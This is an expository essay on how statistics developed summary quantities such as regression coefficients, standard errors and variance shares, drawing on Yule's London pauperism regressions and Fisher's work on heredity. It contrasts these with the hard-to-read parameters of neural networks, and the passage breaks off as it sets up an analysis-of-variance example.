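# How statistics invented summary quantities that made fitted models legible

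## Fitted models and what it means to summarise one

A fitted model is a function that turns inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, into an output, such as a predicted risk of death. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters. A fitting procedure sets them so that the outputs come close to a set of data. A fitted model may have two parameters or trillions.

People usually discuss a fitted model by using a summary quantity rather than the whole function. A summary quantity is a number, short list or curve computed from the model, such as a slope, an odds ratio or a curve of average predictions. When a newspaper reports that a drug halves the odds of a stroke, it gives readers a summary quantity, usually without the model behind it. Statisticians have developed many of these quantities, which doctors, economists and officials use. The neural networks behind current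 AI have no comparable set. Perhaps nobody has invented one yet, or perhaps no short summary of a network could serve the same purpose.

### A line and a network

The plainest fitted model is a straight line. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, fitted one to records of pupils in Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. The input is a pupil's grade in Portuguese and the output is a predicted grade in mathematics:

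predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

The two fitted parameters, 10.46 and 0.77, minimise the average squared gap between predicted and actual maths grades. The first is the predicted maths grade for a pupil with the average Portuguese grade, 12.55. The second is the difference in predicted maths grade between two pupils one point apart in Portuguese. A pupil with 15 in Portuguese therefore has a predicted maths grade of about 12.3. Both parameters are quantities a teacher might ask about, and standard theory gives a margin of error for each (a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.91 for the slope), provided that the assumptions behind the line hold.

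On pupils outside the fitting data, the line's average squared error was 16.0, which means that it typically missed by about four grade points. Freiesleben and colleagues then fitted a neural network with three layers to the same records. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and passes the sums through a fixed non-linear function. Written out, with W for the weight tables, b for the constants and σ for the non-linear functions, the network is

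predicted maths grade = σ₃(W₃ σ₂(W₂ σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃)

The error fell to 8.9, or about three grade points. The comparison with the line is uneven, because the network also used all the other attributes in the data (age, parents' education and so on), while the line used a single grade. Even so, the parameters have clearly lost meaning. They are now the entries of the W and b tables, and none of them can be used to answer a question about pupils. A large weight in the first layer may raise the prediction, lower it or have no effect, depending on all the other weights. As Freiesleben and colleagues put it, every part of the line represents some part of the phenomenon, while the network represents it only as a whole.

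The parameters of a fitted line already summarise it, but a flexible model has to be summarised in a separate step after fitting. *Model interpretation through lower-dimensional posterior summarization* (Woody, Carvalho and Murray, 2019) describes an explicit procedure for doing this, which is to fit the most accurate model available, then project it onto simpler structures and state the uncertainty for each simplification.

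### Knowing every parameter

A trained network needs summarising even though its owner can inspect every number in it. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that the owner also knows every operation and can run any experiment on the network, yet still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. They argue that understanding requires a compact description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Go has no known short list of rules, and however many a player has learned, the remaining ones still matter a good deal. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that networks which match people on complicated tasks also need long descriptions, because the facts about the world that they encode do not compress.

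Fitted models have since grown larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and anyone can download all of them, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Reading them at one per second would take nearly 90,000 years.

AI models can now work out some of what a network does from its weights, at least for small networks. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 plain lists of weights from four small networks trained to play simple video games. Both models named the right game every time. When the team trained networks on three new games, Astra worked out where things sit on the board, which is visible in the first layer of weights, but mostly missed how the games work. In a version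 of Whac-A-Mole, it concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, but the player has to stand there and choose the "do nothing" action to whack it.

The result was different for networks that Astra had written itself, weight by weight and without any training. Its network for the game Breakout has 20,486 weights, only 815 of them nonzero. Two models translated it back into an ordinary computer program without running it, and the program chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. So weights can be readable. This network is legible because it began as a short program, which ordinary training does not. For many tasks, there may be no short program. On handwritten digits, Astra's written networks got 50% right on average, against 97% for a trained network of the same shape. That fits Lillicrap and Kording's suspicion, though it is only one task and three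 attempts.

### An example small enough to see whole

A small function serves as an example. It has two yes/no inputs, x₁ and x₂, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The table gives its output for every possible case, and the last two columns describe two populations to which the function might apply.

| x₁ | x₂ | f(x₁, x₂) | Correlated population | Balanced population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% | 25% |
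| 1 | 0 | 2 | 10% | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 40% | 25% |

The model is f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₁x₂. The last term is an interaction, which means that the effect of one input depends on the value of the other. Switching x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the output when x₂ is 0, and adds 6 when x₂ is 1. Anyone who reports the effect of x₁ as a single number has therefore chosen how to combine the 2 and the 6.

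A tiny neural network can compute the same function. Let ReLU(z) stand for z when z is positive and for 0 otherwise, a common choice for the non-linear step. Here are two networks, each with one hidden unit (an intermediate number between input and output) and direct links from the inputs to the output:

Network A: 2x₁ + x₂ + 4 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Network B: 2x₁ + 5x₂ − 4 ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Both networks return 0, 2, 1 and 7 for the four cases, but the direct weight on x₂ is 1 in network A and 5 in network B. The hidden unit in A switches on when both inputs are present, and the one in B switches on when x₂ is present without x₁. The larger weight in B is an accident of how B is built, so it doesn't show that x₂ is the more important input.

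Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the observations determine it uniquely. Observing cases of all four kinds makes the four outputs of f identifiable, but no number of cases makes the weights identifiable. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys how widely this is true of neural networks. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes, and a layer of only 32 units has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ such orderings. With ReLU, multiplying the weights into a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten also changes nothing. For networks that use tanh, another standard non-linear function, mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, reorderings and sign flips account for all the equivalent sets of weights. ReLU networks can have further, hidden equivalences.

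Networks can still be summarised despite this problem, which affects summaries read from the weights. A summary that depends only on inputs and outputs is the same for A and B.

Sometimes even the outputs are not identifiable. Suppose every case in the data were either (0,0), with output 0, or (1,1), with output 7. Then 7x₁, 7x₂ and 3x₁ + 4x₂ would all fit perfectly, even though the first depends only on x₁, the second only on x₂, and the third on both. The correlated population has a milder version of this problem, because the mixed cases exist but are scarce.

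Nobody needs a summary in this example, because four numbers describe the function completely. Each additional yes/no input doubles the number of rows in the table. With twenty inputs it has 1,048,576 rows, and with thirty it has more than a billion. Nobody can take in a table that long, so any discussion of the function has to rely on quantities that leave out most of what the table contains.

### Summary quantities and their interpretation

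Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, give these quantities a general form. They start from the textbook notion of a statistic, which takes something large, such as a data set, and returns something small, such as its mean. A statistic of a function does the same to a function:

F: (function f, population D, data point x) → k numbers

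The function is the fitted model. The population is a probability distribution over inputs, like the last two columns of the table. The data point is optional and is used when the question concerns one case, such as a particular patient. The result is a list of k numbers, where k may be 1. A curve can be represented as a list of its heights at chosen points.

Under this definition, a summary depends on the population as well as the function. The average output of the example function is 2.5 in the balanced population and 3.1 in the correlated one. A summary reported without its population is therefore incomplete, like an average income reported without a country.

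The definition deliberately does not test a statistic's quality, so even "seventeen times the output at (0,0)" meets it. Bordt and colleagues therefore add a separate condition, that a statistic has an interpretation if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. They argue that popular methods that divide a single prediction among the inputs fail this condition.

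Generalisation error meets this standard. It is the average distance between a fitted model's predictions and the true outcomes over a population of new cases. People intuitively want to know how wrong the model will be on such cases, and generalisation error measures exactly that. The figures of 16.0 and 8.9 for the Portuguese pupils are estimates of it. Its limits are also clear. It does not show which inputs the predictions depend on, and it gives no assurance about pupils in another country.

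No proof can establish that a formula captures an informal idea, because the idea is not itself a formula. Bordt and colleagues describe two kinds of argument that come close. One is convergence, where separate attempts to define the idea turn out to be equivalent. In their example, computability, Turing's machines and two quite different definitions from the 1930s pick out the same functions. The other is derivation, which lists the properties that any acceptable formula must have and then shows that only one formula has them all. A reader who rejects one of those properties has no reason to accept the result.

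In practice, their condition means that people have to name the question they want answered before they can judge whether a model is "interpretable". For example, a model that adds up a separate curve for each input shows directly how a prediction would change with age. Checking whether the model would discriminate against some group once in use calls for other statistics, because the curves do not show this.

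### Model, population, intervention

Even a summary that answers a clear question may describe the fitted model, the population that produced the data, or the result of an intervention in the world. A statement can be true of the model and the population but badly wrong about the intervention.

Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, recounts the best-known case. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues built a model to help a hospital decide which pneumonia patients to admit. It gave patients with asthma a lower predicted risk of death. That correctly described both the model and the population, since fewer of the asthmatic patients in the records had died. But they had survived because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If the hospital had used the model to send asthmatics home, it would have removed the treatment that lowered their risk. The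 team could edit this model, so they removed the association before anyone used it.

The example function shows how the same model can give different summaries in different populations. In the correlated population, the average output is (0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 7) / 0.5 = 6 among cases with x₁ = 1 and 0.2 among cases with x₁ = 0, a difference of 5.8. In the balanced population, the averages are 4.5 and 0.5, a difference of 4. In the correlated population, 80% of cases with x₁ = 1 also have x₂ = 1, compared with 20% of cases with x₁ = 0, so the 5.8 includes part of the contribution of x₂.

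Which measure of an input's importance to report depends on its purpose. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to American health survey data, leaving out body mass index. They then computed the importance of each input in two ways. Body mass index received exactly zero in the calculation that follows the model, but it received a share in the one that follows correlations in the data, because it is correlated with inputs the model does contain. Both results are valid, but they suit different uses. A loan applicant who wants to know what would change a bank's decision needs the importance that is true to the model, while a biologist looking for genes to test further may prefer the one that is true to the data.

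Chen and colleagues call the model-based calculation "interventional", which can mislead, because the calculation changes only the numbers that go into the model and not anyone's actual weight or income. Freiesleben and colleagues insist that even the best possible predictor, together with full knowledge of the population, supports conclusions only about associations unless the scientist adds further assumptions. In the case of the pneumonia records, someone had to know from outside the model that asthma had changed how hospitals treated the patients.

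## Regression coefficients

A coefficient is the number that multiplies an input in a linear model, like the 0.77 in the line for the Portuguese pupils. Its meaning is fairly clear when the model has one input. When there are several, textbooks usually explain each coefficient with the phrase "holding the other variables constant". But fitting a model to old records doesn't involve holding anything constant, and an exact account of what the phrase could mean came a century after the first published method for fitting such equations.

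### Least squares and the orbits of comets

The line for the pupils came from least squares, the standard way to set coefficients, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and observed outcomes. The French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method in 1805 for working out the orbits of comets, and Carl Friedrich Gauss had already used it in astronomy. An astronomer has several sightings of a comet, all slightly wrong. Kepler's laws connect the comet's position at each date to a few unknown numbers, the orbital elements, which describe the size, shape and tilt of its path. Least squares finds the elements that best match all the sightings. Surveyors also used it to find the length of a meridian.

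Corielli (2025), in *George Udny Yule and the Interpretation of Regression Betas*, points out that these coefficients were defined in physics or geometry before anyone collected data, so their meaning was already clear. The difficulty was knowing whether the best-fitting value was also close to the true one. Thomas Bayes had raised the same doubt in the eighteenth century, when Thomas Simpson recommended averaging many measurements to reduce error. If an instrument always reads too high, the average will be too high as well. Legendre did not discuss the problem, but Gauss stated conditions under which the best fit is also a good estimate, chiefly that the errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the circumstances of measurement. When those conditions fail, least squares still gives the best-fitting equation, but its coefficients may be far from the physical constants.

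### A slope as a fraction of a trait

Later in the nineteenth century, Francis Galton fitted lines to data on inheritance, for which he had no theory. He compared the seeds of successive generations of sweet peas, and the heights of parents and their grown children. Offspring differed from the average in the same direction as their parents, but by less, and Galton called this "regression". The ratio between the two deviations was roughly the same for tall and short parents, so a single number, the slope of the line, described it. With a slope of 0.6, for instance, parents 10 cm above average would have children about 6 cm above average. Galton took the slope to be the fraction of the parents' deviation that passed to the child.

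Galton could read it that way because he had only one input. He multiplied each mother's height by a constant to put it on the male scale, then averaged it with the father's. Karl Pearson objected to this merging, and in 1896 he gave each parent a separate input. The two inputs could measure different traits. In one illustration, he predicted a son's artistic sense from the mother's artistic sense and the father's chest measurement. He supposed that the father's chest measurement had no correlation with the son's artistic sense, but that artistic women tended to marry men with large chests.

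Some invented numbers show what happens. Measure all three traits in standard deviations from the average. Let the slope of the son's artistic sense on the mother's be 0.4 when taken alone, and let the correlation between her artistic sense and her husband's chest be 0.5. Least squares then gives

son's predicted artistic sense = 0.53 × (mother's artistic sense) − 0.27 × (father's chest)

This works as a prediction. A mother one standard deviation above average typically has a husband half a standard deviation above average, and the two terms together add up to 0.4. But the coefficients are very odd if they are read as fractions of a trait passed on. The mother would pass on 53% of her artistic sense instead of 40% only because her husband was also measured, and his fraction would be negative. Pearson still kept Galton's language, and wrote that "exceptional physique in the father will reduce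 the exceptional artistic sense" that a son inherits from his mother. He did see that the result came entirely from who marries whom. Corielli finds no later paper in which Pearson returned to the general question of what the coefficients mean.

### Paupers in London

The question became pressing when a statistician wanted to use coefficients to settle a policy argument. Under the English Poor Law, destitute people received support either inside a workhouse or outside it, and officials called support outside the workhouse out-relief. Denis and Docherty, in *Late Nineteenth Century Britain*, trace the argument to Charles Booth, a businessman who surveyed the poor and wanted pensions for the old. In 1894 Booth compared groups of similar Poor Law unions, the local districts that administered relief, and concluded that the proportion of out-relief had no general relation to the amount of pauperism.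 Charles Loch, secretary of the Charity Organisation Society, attacked the finding. His society held that easy out-relief encouraged people to become paupers.

George Udny Yule, who had studied under Pearson, took up the question with multiple regression in 1899. He related changes to changes. His reason appears in his later textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, first published in 1911: people who blame lax administration for a district's pauperism presumably mean that pauperism rose as administration became lax, or would fall if it became stricter. He sorted about 600 unions into rural, mixed, urban and metropolitan, took the decades 1871–81 and 1881–91 separately, and fitted eight equations with a slide rule. The one for the 32 London unions in 1871–81 was

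% change in pauperism = 13.19 + 0.755 × (% change in out-relief ratio) − 0.022 × (% change in share aged over 65) − 0.322 × (% change in population)

In an encyclopedia article, *Linear Statistical Models for Causation*, the statistician David Freedman works through one row of Yule's data. In Kensington, the out-relief ratio (the number of people relieved outside the workhouse divided by the number inside) fell by 95%, the share of old people rose by 4% and the population grew by 36%. From these changes, Yule's regression equation predicts a 70% fall in pauperism. The actual fall was 73%.

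Yule included age and population because an equation with out-relief alone would allow what he called a "double interpretation". Out-relief might act on pauperism directly, or economic and social changes might drive both. He argued that including the other factors largely removes this ambiguity, because the out-relief term then gives the change due to out-relief "when all the others are kept constant".

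But the other variables had not stayed constant. No two of the 32 unions had the same change in both age structure and population, so Yule could not have compared even one pair with both held constant. After dividing the changes in pauperism among their supposed causes, he also added a footnote asking readers to take "due to" as "associated with".

### The partial regression theorem

Yule had already shown that his coefficients were some sort of average when the data did not follow a joint normal (bell-shaped) distribution. In 1907 he proved that each coefficient in an equation with many inputs is also the slope of an ordinary one-input regression, and he identified the two variables in that regression. Corielli considers this the first general interpretation of a regression coefficient.

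The proof is short. Measure the outcome y and the inputs x₁, x₂ and so on from their averages, so that every average is zero. Least squares gives

y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + e

where e is the error left over in each case.

1. The errors are uncorrelated with every input. Changing b₁ by a small amount d turns the average squared error into avg(e²) − 2d·avg(e·x₁) + d²·avg(x₁²). If avg(e·x₁) were not zero, a small d with the same sign would reduce this, so b₁ would not have been the best value. The same holds for every other input. With only one input x, it follows that the slope is avg(x·y) / avg(x²).
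2. Regress x₁ on the other inputs and keep the residual r, the part of x₁ that they fail to predict. By step 1, r is uncorrelated with all the other inputs.
3. Multiply the equation for y by r and average over the cases. The terms in x₂, x₃ and so on vanish because of step 2. The term in e vanishes because r is itself a combination of inputs, all of them uncorrelated with e. This leaves avg(r·y) = b₁·avg(r·x₁).
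4. Since x₁ is a combination of the other inputs plus r, and r is uncorrelated with that combination, avg(r·x₁) equals avg(r²). So b₁ = avg(r·y) / avg(r²), which is the slope of y on r.

Yule's version also removes the other inputs from y. This gives the same coefficient, because the part removed is uncorrelated with r. Many people call the result the Frisch–Waugh theorem, after two economists who published it in 1933 without citing him.

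A coefficient is therefore a comparison between cases whose x₁ is higher or lower than their other inputs would predict. In Pearson's example, the 0.53 applies to how far a mother's artistic sense exceeds what her husband's chest would predict. In London, the 0.755 applies to unions that cut out-relief more or less than their population and age structure would predict. Yule's textbook still describes the other variables as "kept constant", but adds that the equation allows for them "so far as this may be done with a linear equation". Corielli notes that today's textbooks often repeat both phrasings side by side.

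The example function from the previous section, f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 4x₁x₂, shows the calculation. In the correlated population, where the inputs usually agree, regressing x₁ on x₂ gives a predicted x₁ of 0.2 when x₂ is 0 and 0.8 when x₂ is 1.

| x₁ | x₂ | Share of cases | x₁ predicted from x₂ | Residual r | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1 |
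| 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7 |

The average of r·f is 0.16 − 0.08 + 0.56 = 0.64, and the average of r² is 0.16, so the coefficient on x₁ is 4. The same steps for x₂ give 3, and the full fitted equation is −0.4 + 4x₁ + 3x₂. When each variable is fitted alone, the slopes are 5.8 for x₁ and 5.4 for x₂. The slope for x₁ falls from 5.8 to 4 in the full equation because the proportion of cases with x₂ = 1 is 0.6 higher when x₁ = 1 than when x₁ = 0, and x₂ has a coefficient of 3, which accounts for the difference of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.

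Fitting the predictors jointly removes the part of each slope that came from correlation with the other predictors. Even so, switching x₁ on changes the outcome by either 2 or 6, never by their average, 4.

### How far chance could move a coefficient

Yule had data on only 32 unions, so his coefficient of 0.755 might partly reflect chance. He and Pearson had formulas for the likely error of a coefficient, but these relied on large-sample theory and assumed that the variables jointly followed a normal distribution. Aldrich's *Fisher and Regression* (2005) reports that Yule printed the errors with a warning that they might not be valid for his data.

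In 1922 Ronald Fisher, then working on agricultural data, gave regression a better foundation. He assumed only that, for given values of the inputs, the outcome varies normally around a linear function of them, with the same spread everywhere. How the inputs vary no longer mattered, so the same theory covered an experimenter who chooses doses of fertiliser and a statistician who takes whatever values a census supplies. Aldrich describes this as a merger of Gauss's theory of measurement errors and the newer theory of correlation, two traditions that Pearson had insisted on keeping apart.

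The usual measure of a coefficient's uncertainty is its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. In Fisher's model,

standard error of b₁ = s / √(sum of r² over all cases)

Here s is the typical size of the equation's errors, and r is the same residual as in Yule's theorem. When the other inputs predict x₁ almost perfectly, r is tiny and the standard error is huge, because x₁ hardly varies independently of them in the data. Dividing the coefficient by its standard error gives a t-statistic. If the true coefficient were zero, the t-statistic would fall outside the range from −2 to 2 in about one sample in twenty.

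Freedman (1997), in *From Association to Causation via Regression*, refitted the London equation and supplied the standard errors. The out-relief coefficient was 0.752, with a standard error of 0.135 and a t-statistic of 5.57, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.48 to 1.03. The coefficient on the share of old people was 0.056, where Yule had −0.022, a difference Freedman attributes to rounding. Its standard error was 0.223, so neither figure is distinguishable from zero and the change of sign is unimportant, which a reader could not tell from Yule's figures alone.

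The standard error, however, depends on the model being right. Yule did not draw his 32 unions at random from a larger collection, so "chance" here has to mean that everything left out of the equation behaves like random noise, and a low standard error is not evidence that it does.

### When the true relation is not a line

In *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions* (1980), the econometrician Halbert White examined what a least-squares fit estimates when the true relation is not linear. With enough data, the fitted equation approaches the linear function closest to the true one on average over the population. Its slope does not generally equal the slope of the true curve at a given point.

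Suppose the outcome is exactly x². The best-fitting line has a slope of 1 if the cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 10 if they are spread evenly between 0 and 10. If they are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the slope is zero, even though x determines the outcome completely. A zero coefficient therefore doesn't prove that an input is irrelevant.

In the example, the coefficient of 4 for x₁ is a weighted average of the two real effects, 2 and 6. Each effect is weighted by the size of its x₂ group times the variance of x₁ within that group. In the correlated population, each group contains half the cases and x₁ has a variance of 0.16 in both, so the weights are equal.

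Now change the population. Keep two groups of equal size, but let x₁ be 1 for half of the cases with x₂ = 0 and for 90% of the cases with x₂ = 1. The variances are then 0.25 and 0.09, and the coefficient is

(0.25 × 2 + 0.09 × 6) / (0.25 + 0.09) = 3.06

The function has not changed. Half of the cases would still gain 2 from switching x₁ on and half would gain 6, so the average effect over the population is still 4. The coefficient is lower because least squares gives more weight to groups in which x₁ varies more. Reporting 3.06 as "the average effect of x₁" would be a mistake even with unlimited data and no missing variables.

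In *Models as Approximations I* (2019), Buja and colleagues pursued these consequences by treating a coefficient as a property of the joint distribution of inputs and outcome, which exists whether or not the linear model is true. This makes the coefficient a summary quantity in the sense of Bordt and colleagues, defined partly by the population. Part of Fisher's simplification no longer holds, because the coefficient again depends on how the inputs vary when the relation is curved.

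The effect on standard errors can be large. In samples of 100 cases from the correlated population, the coefficient on x₁ varies because the mix of cases changes, even though the example function contains no randomness. Fisher's formula gives a standard error of about 0.20, but the actual spread of the coefficients is about 0.36. Most of the difference comes from the mixed cases, where only one input is present. A sample has only about twenty of them, and they have both the largest errors and the largest residuals r, so a few more or fewer change the coefficient considerably. Buja and colleagues recommend standard errors that remain valid in this situation, such as those from White's formula or from repeatedly resampling whole cases.

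An analyst can also summarize a nonlinear model by fitting a line to its outputs over a chosen population. In the correlated population, the two small networks from the previous section, whose weights on x₂ were 1 and 5, both get coefficients of 4 and 3. The line does not show the interaction between x₁ and x₂ unless the analyst adds x₁x₂ as an input.

### Reading down a column of coefficients

Published regressions usually list their coefficients in a column, where readers can easily compare them. But raw coefficients depend on units. For example, a coefficient per year is twelve times the same coefficient per month. A common remedy is to measure every variable in standard deviations. For London in 1871–81, the standardised coefficients are 0.58 for out-relief and −0.57 for population, so the two look about equally important.

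In *Linear Statistical Models for Causation*, Freedman uses a spring to show a drawback of standardising coefficients. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it, and the coefficient on weight is a physical property of the spring. The standardised coefficient is approximately √(b²v / (b²v + σ²)), where b is the raw coefficient, v the variance of the weights and σ² the variance of the measurement error. If b and σ² both equal 1, an experimenter whose weights have a variance of 1 gets 0.71, while another who tests the same spring with weights that have a variance of 9 gets 0.95.

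Comparing coefficients also fails when readers ignore the uncertainty in the estimates. *Linear Statistical Models for Causation* recounts Gibson's study of political repression in the United States during the McCarthy era. Gibson regressed repressive state laws on the tolerance of ordinary citizens and of local elites, and obtained standardised coefficients of −0.06 and −0.35 respectively. Only the coefficient for elites was statistically significant, and he concluded that elites were responsible. But the difference between the two coefficients was not significant, so the data could not rule out that they were equal.

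A subtler mistake is to read every coefficient as the same kind of effect. Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named it in *The Table 2 Fallacy* (2013), after the table in which medical papers often print their regression results. Suppose researchers want to estimate the effect of blood pressure on a score for stroke risk, and they include smoking because it affects both. Smoking adds 3 points directly and raises blood pressure by 10 units, each of which adds 0.2 points. The joint equation correctly gives 0.2 for blood pressure and 3 for smoking. But taking up smoking raises the score by 5 points, because the higher blood pressure adds another 2. The coefficient of 3 is the effect of smoking with blood pressure held fixed, while most readers have the total effect in mind.

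If poverty leads people to smoke and separately raises their risk of stroke, the smoking coefficient of 3 will include some of the effect of poverty. The blood-pressure coefficient can still be sound, as long as poverty affects blood pressure only through smoking. The researchers chose their inputs to isolate the effect of blood pressure, and estimating the effect of smoking may require a different equation.

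Yule's data show how much a coefficient depends on its companions. *Replication of Yule's 1899 Analysis of the Effect of Change in Out-Relief* contains four fits to the London figures, with standard errors in brackets:

| Inputs | Out-relief ratio | Share over 65 | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-relief only | 0.765 (0.189) | | |
| Out-relief, age | 0.718 (0.176) | 0.606 (0.248) | |
| Out-relief, age, population | 0.752 (0.135) | 0.056 (0.223) | −0.311 (0.067) |
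| Out-relief, population | 0.756 (0.132) | | −0.320 (0.056) |

The out-relief coefficient barely changes. Yule's theorem implies this because age and population together account for only 1.5% of the variance of the change in out-relief, so the residual r is almost the original variable. The age coefficient falls from 0.606, which is significant by the usual test, to almost nothing when population is added. Fast-growing districts had become younger. In Fulham, Wandsworth, Camberwell and West Ham, the population grew by more than 65% while the share of old people fell by between 9% and 17%. Without population in the equation, the age coefficient reflects the difference between growing and stagnant districts.

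### From association to intervention

The stability of the out-relief coefficient helps Yule's case because age structure and population growth, as he measured them, cannot explain the association. Freedman objects on other grounds. As with the pneumonia records, an association need not show what an intervention would do. He points out that regression describes the unions where out-relief happened to fall by half, and no calculation on their data can prove that ordering such a cut would give the same result.

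He illustrates the gap with invented but realistic rates of cervical cancer. The rate is 100 per 100,000 among all women and 80 among women who have had neither herpes nor chlamydia. These rates would be the same whether those infections cause the cancer or are only signs of exposure to human papilloma virus, which was already the favoured explanation when he wrote. In the first case, eliminating the infections should lower the overall rate to 80. In the second, it would hardly change the rate.

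Freedman lists several rival explanations for Yule's London results. A union flooded with paupers might be unable to build workhouses fast enough and turn to out-relief, in which case pauperism would cause out-relief. Generous unions might attract paupers from their neighbours. The economist Arthur Pigou argued at the time that the unions which restricted out-relief were also much better run in general, so good administration could have reduced pauperism by other means. The historian Stephen Stigler replied that Yule could not have disproved this speculation with his data. In Freedman's view, this reply lets Yule plead ignorance. Yule had tried to include a measure of economic conditions, but found it unsatisfactory and used population growth as a rough substitute.

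The coefficients also changed over time. For the same London unions in 1881–91, the out-relief coefficient was 0.324, less than half its earlier value, and the coefficient on age went from −0.022 to 1.37. An orbital element or the stiffness of a spring has a value independent of any particular set of measurements. If the effect of out-relief had no such stable value, it would be unclear which of the two estimates a government should have used to forecast the effect of a change in policy.

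Freedman accepted regression as a way to summarise data, and as a way to predict when repeated checks show that the system is stable. For those purposes, the whole equation matters more than the individual coefficients. Causal claims rest on the individual coefficients, and he knew of no case in which regression had succeeded as a method for discovering causes, though he allowed that he might have missed some. His objections mean that the coefficient of 0.755 cannot settle whether out-relief affected pauperism.

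More elaborate models can address some of the objections. Yule's full dataset has not survived, but he took it from public records, and *Census and Poor Law Union Data, 1871-1891* documents a reconstruction with slight differences. Plewis (2018), in *Multiple regression, longitudinal data and welfare in the 19th century*, re-examined Yule's conclusions by fitting multilevel and fixed-effects models to reconstructed data. A multilevel model allows for differences between districts and estimates their size. A fixed-effects model compares each district only with itself at other dates, which removes any influence that never changes. It would therefore account for a union having always been well run, but not for its administration improving in the same years as it cut out-relief, which is close to what Pigou had described.

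## Variance decompositions

A variance decomposition divides the variance of an outcome, which is its average squared distance from its mean, into variance shares, the fractions assigned to separate sources. Coefficients do not give these fractions. Yule's London equation has one coefficient for out-relief and another for population growth, but neither is the fraction of the differences in pauperism that its input accounts for. A decomposition also handles inputs without a scale, such as the variety of a potato or the family a child belongs to, for which coefficients are awkward.

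### Why squares add

The name "variance" comes from Fisher (1918), in *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*. He wanted to show that Mendel's laws, which describe how separate units of heredity pass from parents to offspring, could account for a continuous trait such as height. Suppose two causes move a person's height away from the average by amounts a and b, each with an average of zero. The squared deviation is

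(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

Over the whole population, a² and b² average to the two variances. If the causes are independent, 2ab averages to zero, so the variances add, though their square roots, the standard deviations, do not. Two independent causes with standard deviations of 3 cm and 4 cm produce a combined standard deviation of 5 cm, because 9 + 16 = 25. They account for 36% and 64% of the variance.

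Fisher used Pearson and Alice Lee's published correlations between relatives. The correlation r between brothers' heights was 0.54. If brothers vary around their family's average with variance V, the average squared difference between two brothers is 2V. It is also 2σ²(1 − r), where σ² is the variance of the whole population. V is therefore σ²(1 − r), or 46% of the total variance, and the other 54% is between families.

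Fisher then asked how much of the variance in children's heights their parents' heights could account for. One parent's height had a correlation of 0.51 with the child's, so it accounted for the square of that, or 26%. Two parents whose heights were uncorrelated would account for 51%. But tall people tend to marry tall people, and with a correlation of 0.28 between spouses, the two parents together accounted for only 40%. Fisher explained that part of the mother's contribution is already included in the father's.

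To connect these figures to genes, he needed a further division. Everyone carries two copies of each gene. Take a variant that adds 2 cm to height whether a person has one copy or two, a pattern that geneticists call complete dominance. Fisher fitted a least-squares line to height against the number of copies (0, 1 or 2). The variance along the line is the additive variance, and the variance around it is the dominance variance. Charlesworth and Edwards (2018), in *A century of variance*, give formulas for both. If people mate at random, this variant's contribution divides as follows:

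| Frequency of the variant | Additive share | Dominance share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 90% | 18% | 82% |

The variant has the same effect on the body in all three populations. Only its frequency differs.

The division is useful because a parent passes on one copy of each gene, so parents and children resemble each other only through the additive part. Siblings can inherit the same pair of copies, so they share some of the dominance part too. Fisher used the difference between the parent-child and sibling correlations to estimate dominance. For height, he assigned 62% of the variance to additive effects, 21% to dominance and 17% to people's tendency to marry others of similar height. That left nothing for the environment, and he thought it very unlikely that causes outside heredity accounted for as much as 5%.

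Charlesworth and Edwards, citing modern research, put the genetic share of the variation in height at about 80% within a single population. They also report that siblings' extra resemblance comes mainly from growing up together, whereas Fisher had treated the environment as random noise that siblings do not share. His arithmetic was sound, but it could divide the variance only among the causes he had put in the model. He did warn readers against "loose phrases about the 'percentage of causation'", because a variance share describes a population and not any individual in it.

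### The analysis-of-variance table

Fisher later took charge of 66 years of crop records at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. In 1923 he and Winifred Mackenzie published the first analysis-of-variance table, for a trial of potato varieties and manures. Experimenters have an advantage over people who study human families because they can grow every variety with every manure equally often. This makes variety and manure uncorrelated, so their contributions to the variance add.

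A smaller example is enough to show how such a table works. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, put numbers to a thought experiment by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Seeds from one genetically mixed variety grow in two pots of washed sand. Both pots receive a nutrient solution, but the solution for pot 2 lacks nitrogen. The plants in pot 1 reach heights of 5, 4, 6 and 3, in arbitrary units, and those in pot 2 reach 2, 1.8, 2 and 1.4. The table for these eight plants is

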